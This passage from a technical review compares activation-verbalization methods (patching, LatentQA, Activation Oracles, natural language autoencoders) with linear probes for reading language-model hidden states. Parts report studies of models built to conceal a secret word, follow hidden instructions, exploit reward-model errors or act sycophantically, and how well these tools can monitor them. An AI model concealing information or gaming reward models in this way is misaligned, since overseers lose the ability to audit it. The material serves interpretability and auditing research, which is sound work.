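It is also unclear how much information any of the methods read from the states, because the paper reports no score for always choosing the most common answer. That strategy could do better than picking one of ten answers at random, which would be right 10% of the time.

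Another of their experiments suggests that much of the success did not require the hidden states to contain the facts. They took states from an ordinary Llama model that had never learned about the fantasy people, and gave them to a verbalizer that had. Patching averaged 37% and LIT 27%, about the same as before. A faithful reading would have scored close to zero. The verbalizer could not have obtained the facts from the other model, but it could have recognised names it had learned or guessed from a short list of answers.

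Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may need to share the knowledge of the model it describes. Their results support this less well than they support a caution that a correct answer may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from the model it describes. The verbalizer had not seen the 40 test people before, so training could have taught it the list of possible answers but not the facts about those people.

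### Comparisons in the first ten layers

Li and colleagues report results for individual early layers in one experiment. They used a target prompt like the entity-description one and patched each state into the layer it came from. The people and facts came from the shuffled dataset.

When both models had learned the shuffled facts, accuracy was 31% at layer 1, peaked at 35% at layer 5 and fell to 19% at layer 10. When only the model under study had learned them, accuracy was 2–3% in all ten layers, about the same as when neither model had.

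The score at layer 1 is probably high because the last piece of the name often identified the person and the verbalizer supplied the facts. After one layer, the model has had little chance to combine a person's names, let alone retrieve facts about them. If the hidden state had already contained those facts, a verbalizer that could produce the ordinary words for countries and sports should have been able to report at least some of them. A curve that starts high in the first layer can therefore reflect information stored in the decoder more than information in the layer.

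In a different experiment, patching did convey something the verbalizer didn't know, but only from late layers. Li and colleagues listed a person's shuffled attributes, ended the prompt with "Their name is", and patched the last state into a verbalizer that had learned the original facts. The verbalizer produced part of the right name in 14% of cases at layers 30 and 31, but never the full name. By those layers, the model that read the prompt was about to write the first name anyway, and Li and colleagues point out that a logit lens would be a simpler way to read it.

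The comparison between SelfIE and linear probes described earlier avoids some of these difficulties. A model's general knowledge helps little in identifying an object's condition in a text game, because the condition depends on what has happened in that game. Chen and colleagues also used a fixed target layer and two possible answers, which removes the advantage of repeated attempts.

Under those conditions, patching did not clearly outperform the probe, and its readings were still worse in earlier layers. The test covers only one model and one kind of property, but it suggests that patching's large advantage in GPT-J's early layers came partly from questions that the target model could answer once it recognised the subject.

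## Do models trained to describe activations do better?

When researchers choose a property in advance, linear probes have matched or beaten trained verbalizers in most direct comparisons so far. But verbalizers can reveal things that nobody has thought to train a probe for. There is little evidence about early layers, because most researchers read hidden states from the middle of a model or about two-thirds of the way through.

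### Training on questions and answers

Patching depends on a model's untrained ability to make sense of a hidden state in an unfamiliar prompt. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training a model to do this. They called the task LatentQA (answering questions about hidden states in ordinary language) and the training method latent interpretation tuning, or LIT. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works:

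1. Take a conversation whose system prompt (the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message) tells the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate.
2. Run the model under study on it and store hidden states from the system prompt, from the user's message, or from the message and the reply.
3. Put the stored states in place of placeholder tokens in the verbalizer's prompt, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
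4. Adjust the verbalizer's weights to make the known answer more probable.

If q is the question, h the stored states and a₁, a₂, … the tokens of the answer, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, q, h)

Unlike a probe, the decoder here is a whole language model, which can answer in any words.

The LIT results on Llama described earlier are averages over layers 1 to 15, so they don't show how the method did in the first ten layers.

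### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and called them Activation Oracles. They kept the LatentQA conversations and added seven classification datasets, reworded as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" They also trained the oracle to read the states of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. Any text can supply examples for this task. They used about a million examples in total.

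The oracle's prompt gives the layer number and one placeholder for each hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, the vector hᵢ at placeholder i becomes

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where vᵢ is the state from the model under study and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The added vector is therefore always as long as the one already there, whichever layer it came from. Almost all of the oracle's layers then process it. As with patching into a low target layer, this gives the oracle a chance to retrieve facts that the state didn't contain.

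Training used states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, or layers 9, 18 and 27 in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The oracles' training therefore included one early layer, but the main tests used only states from the middle layer.

Some of those tests used models that withhold information. In a set called Taboo, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B hints at a secret word but never writes it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Linear probes are poorly suited to such tests, because training one would require labelled hidden states from models that keep the same secret.

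Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, compared oracles trained on different layers of Qwen3-8B. Layer 22 worked best, scoring 0.025 higher than layer 18 on their own benchmark, where chance is 0 and the original recipe scored 0.244. Giving the oracle layers 21 to 25 together raised the gain to 0.05. Many of the benchmark's questions are about a model's reasoning and behaviour, so the best layer for recognising a country's name could well be earlier. Bauer and colleagues also warn that the best depth may depend on the model and the application.

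### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and Activation Oracles need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a second model can rebuild the hidden state from its description, and this test needs no labels.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and outputs a vector R(z). Training goes as follows:

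1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, focusing on what a model would need in order to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the snippet's last hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce that state from the summary.
2. The verbalizer then writes descriptions of new hidden states, without any summaries to imitate.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector. The smaller its squared distance from h, the higher the verbalizer's reward.
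4. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward descriptions more likely, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor on the same descriptions.

In symbols, with h̄ as the average hidden state,

error = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

variance explained = 1 − error / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Variance explained works like the R² of a regression. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step alone and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. The verbalizer could lower the error without writing readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalise it for drifting from the style it learned in the first step.

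Their main NLAs, for three Claude models, each read one layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The four NLAs they released for open models use a similar depth, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026).

One experiment studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Descriptions from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model errors and sometimes named the study. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's specific habits, but not the idea behind them. A description from one layer can therefore leave out something that a description from an earlier layer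 would include.

### Readings from earlier layers

At least one trained verbalizer has read early layers with some success. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and then gave it hidden states from other layers. The table compares this study with the others. "Same" means the tests used the training layers.

| Study | Model (layers) | Layers in training | Layers in the main tests |
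|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) and three others | 25%, 50% and 75% of depth | 50% of depth |
| Bauer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | 18 or 22; 21–25 together | Same |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Two-thirds of depth | Same |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Altered Claude Haiku 3.5 | Just before the midpoint | Same |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 20 | Same |
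| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B (48) | 32 | Same |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B (62) | 41 | Same |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B (80) | 53 | Same |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B (36) | 24 | 24; also earlier layers |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B (36) | 8–35 together | Same |

Bazzani and Mossing used Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B and read the activations at the token that opens the assistant's turn. For six secret words, including "snow" and "ship", the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on.

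This shows that the method can work in early layers, but it is a favourable case. The six models seem to have been picked from the 20 Taboo models because they showed the effect. A secret word may also be easier to find in early layers than most properties, because fine-tuning can make the first layers write it into the hidden state regardless of the prompt. The model doesn't have to assemble a name or compare two inputs first.

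In a second experiment, the researchers added a vector for a concept to Qwen's hidden states at layer 12, so they knew which concept the states contained. The NLA named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. This shows only that the NLA can read a concept that is already clear at layer 12, and ordinary text may not produce such clear concepts at that depth.

Bazzani and Mossing then trained an NLA that receives layers 8 to 35 at once. It was better than the original at finding the six words and the added concepts, and about as good or better on the other tests. But its descriptions don't identify which of the 28 layers a word came from, so they can't show at which layer the model first represented it. The researchers point out that because the reconstructor had to rebuild only layer 24, the verbalizer may leave out information from other layers that doesn't help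 rebuild that layer. Training the reconstructor to rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 as well brought no clear benefit.

An NLA trained only on an early layer might learn to do little more than quote the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a reconstructor the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, it explained 64% of the variance at layer 24. Early hidden states have passed through fewer layers that could add distant context, so nearby tokens would probably explain even more of their variance.

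### Comparisons with linear probes

Chalnev's post *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which independently proposed nearly the same method as the NLA, has the most detailed comparison. Chalnev trained a decoder to describe hidden states from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens. GPT-5 then answered a yes-or-no question from each description, and a linear probe answered the same question from the hidden state itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens.

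| Question | Probe, last token | Decoder, last token | Probe, average | Decoder, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
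| Language, decoder trained on multilingual text | 99.5 | 78.5 | 99.2 | 85.5 |

The probe did better in every comparison. It was trained on each question, which gave it an advantage over the decoder, which had to fit everything into a short description with no information about what GPT-5 would need. Chalnev concludes that someone who knows the question in advance should train a probe.

A verbalizer can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. In the language results, a probe could identify the language almost perfectly, but the decoder trained on English text was close to chance. Multilingual training fixed much of the problem.

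Arithmetic gave a similar result. Chalnev had the decoder describe the hidden state after prompts such as "4 * 7 = ". The descriptions contained the exact answer for 46% of problems with one-digit answers and for none of those with two- or three-digit answers. A linear probe found the first digit of every two-digit answer. Chalnev doesn't report whether the probe was tested on new problems, which matters because there are few simple products and 7 × 4 has the same answer as 4 × 7. If the probe does as well on new problems, the decoder missed information that the probe could recover.

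Oracles answer a specific question, so they avoid the limits of a general description. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles further on individual tasks from a benchmark of hard questions about models' reasoning, but the oracles consistently did no better than simple linear probes. In the earlier tests on fictional people, LIT and a linear probe performed about equally well.

An oracle can read hidden states better than its written answers suggest, so some low scores come from how researchers count answers. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle answered "No" to nearly everything and was right 50% of the time. But Bauer and colleagues found that it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when "Yes" was correct. Ranking cases by that score put a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

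Chalnev's comparison used layer 18 of 36 and the LIT comparison used layer 15 of 32. Linear probes tend to do worse in earlier layers, so these results don't rule out an advantage for verbalizers there.

### Text inversion and attempts to control for it

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) raised several objections to oracles. According to Bauer and colleagues, these include that oracles make false claims, give vague answers and rely on text inversion, which means reconstructing the input and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues' training partly encourages text inversion, because one of its tasks is to predict the tokens before a hidden state.

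Chalnev describes the same problem. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. It recovered the outline of the story and made up the details. A decoder that recovers a math problem this well might also solve it while writing the description.

Bauer and colleagues tried to make text inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received hidden states only from the first part. Replacing the LatentQA conversations with this data raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change.

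The new questions make text inversion harder but don't rule it out. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, so if it recovers the first part, it may be able to continue the reasoning much as that model would.

A stronger control keeps the text the same and changes the model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the released NLAs on Taboo versions of all four open models. For each model, they compared versions that concealed "moon", "ship" and "snow", on prompts containing none of these words. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the version's own word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain that difference, since it would produce the same answer for all three versions.

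Blasi Núñez and colleagues went further by subtracting the original model's hidden state from the Taboo model's at the same token of the same text, which cancels much of what the two states have in common. The NLA's descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where nothing in the text could have hinted at the word. Both studies show that NLAs can provide privileged information, but they used layers about two-thirds of the way through the model.

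Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that a model can't report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen did better from an NLA's descriptions than from the text itself for almost every wording of the questions.

This makes the descriptions useful to someone auditing Qwen, but it doesn't rule out text inversion. The text contains clues to these attributes, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when given only the text. An NLA could have recovered enough of the wording to guess the attributes itself.

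### False claims and vague ones

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included the name of a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more often true. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

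Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA data. They argue that its questions often require details that are hard to recover from the hidden states, so an oracle trained on them may learn to guess. Their full set of changes raised a score for avoiding unsupported details from 68.8% to 84.6%, although the score dropped temporarily when the new data made answers more specific.

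Keeping only answers that recur across several samples also improves accuracy, but it discards many answers. On a Taboo test, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. That is about 18 correct answers per 100 cases, compared with 47 without the filter.

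Penalising false claims directly can make descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA avoided mistakes by making less specific claims. For example, it described an event only as "involving Korean language or cultural participation", where the original NLA had tried to name the university. Applying the reward only for the last 50 rounds of training made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

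### Identifying a hidden state without explaining it

A description can contain false claims and still let the reconstructor produce a vector close enough to identify the original hidden state. Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 hidden states and used the reconstructor to turn each one back into a vector. The vector's closest match was the correct state 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this mostly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions are good. The probe comparison supports that interpretation, since the same method gave poor answers about gender and language.

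Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap on one released NLA. The test passes a description c through the reconstructor and compares the result with the real hidden state:

score(c) = cos(h, R(c))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In all 320 comparisons, the state's own description scored higher than the description of a state from another conversation. When compared with a copy of itself that had one claim changed to be false, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

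The test treats the NLA's own description as true, but these descriptions often contain errors, so some of the 35 comparisons may have been between two false descriptions, which could lower the score. Even so, if changing a claim barely affects the reconstructor's output, training does little to make the verbalizer get that claim right.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out a hidden state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does in the model. To check the description's accuracy, they favour changing the state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

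Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such tests. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the NLA's description with a mouse. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description of how the model's answers would be scored made the model more likely to follow the user's instructions.

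Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits affect the model's choices but question what they reveal about its original state. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. That seems right for the mouse, which the researchers introduced themselves. The edits are better evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model than that the verbalizer's original description was correct.

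Bazzani and Mossing's results also suggest that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better descriptions. Scores on all of their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the NLA got worse at revealing how Qwen had solved math problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because descriptions have limited space, details that help the reconstructor may displace ones more useful to a reader.
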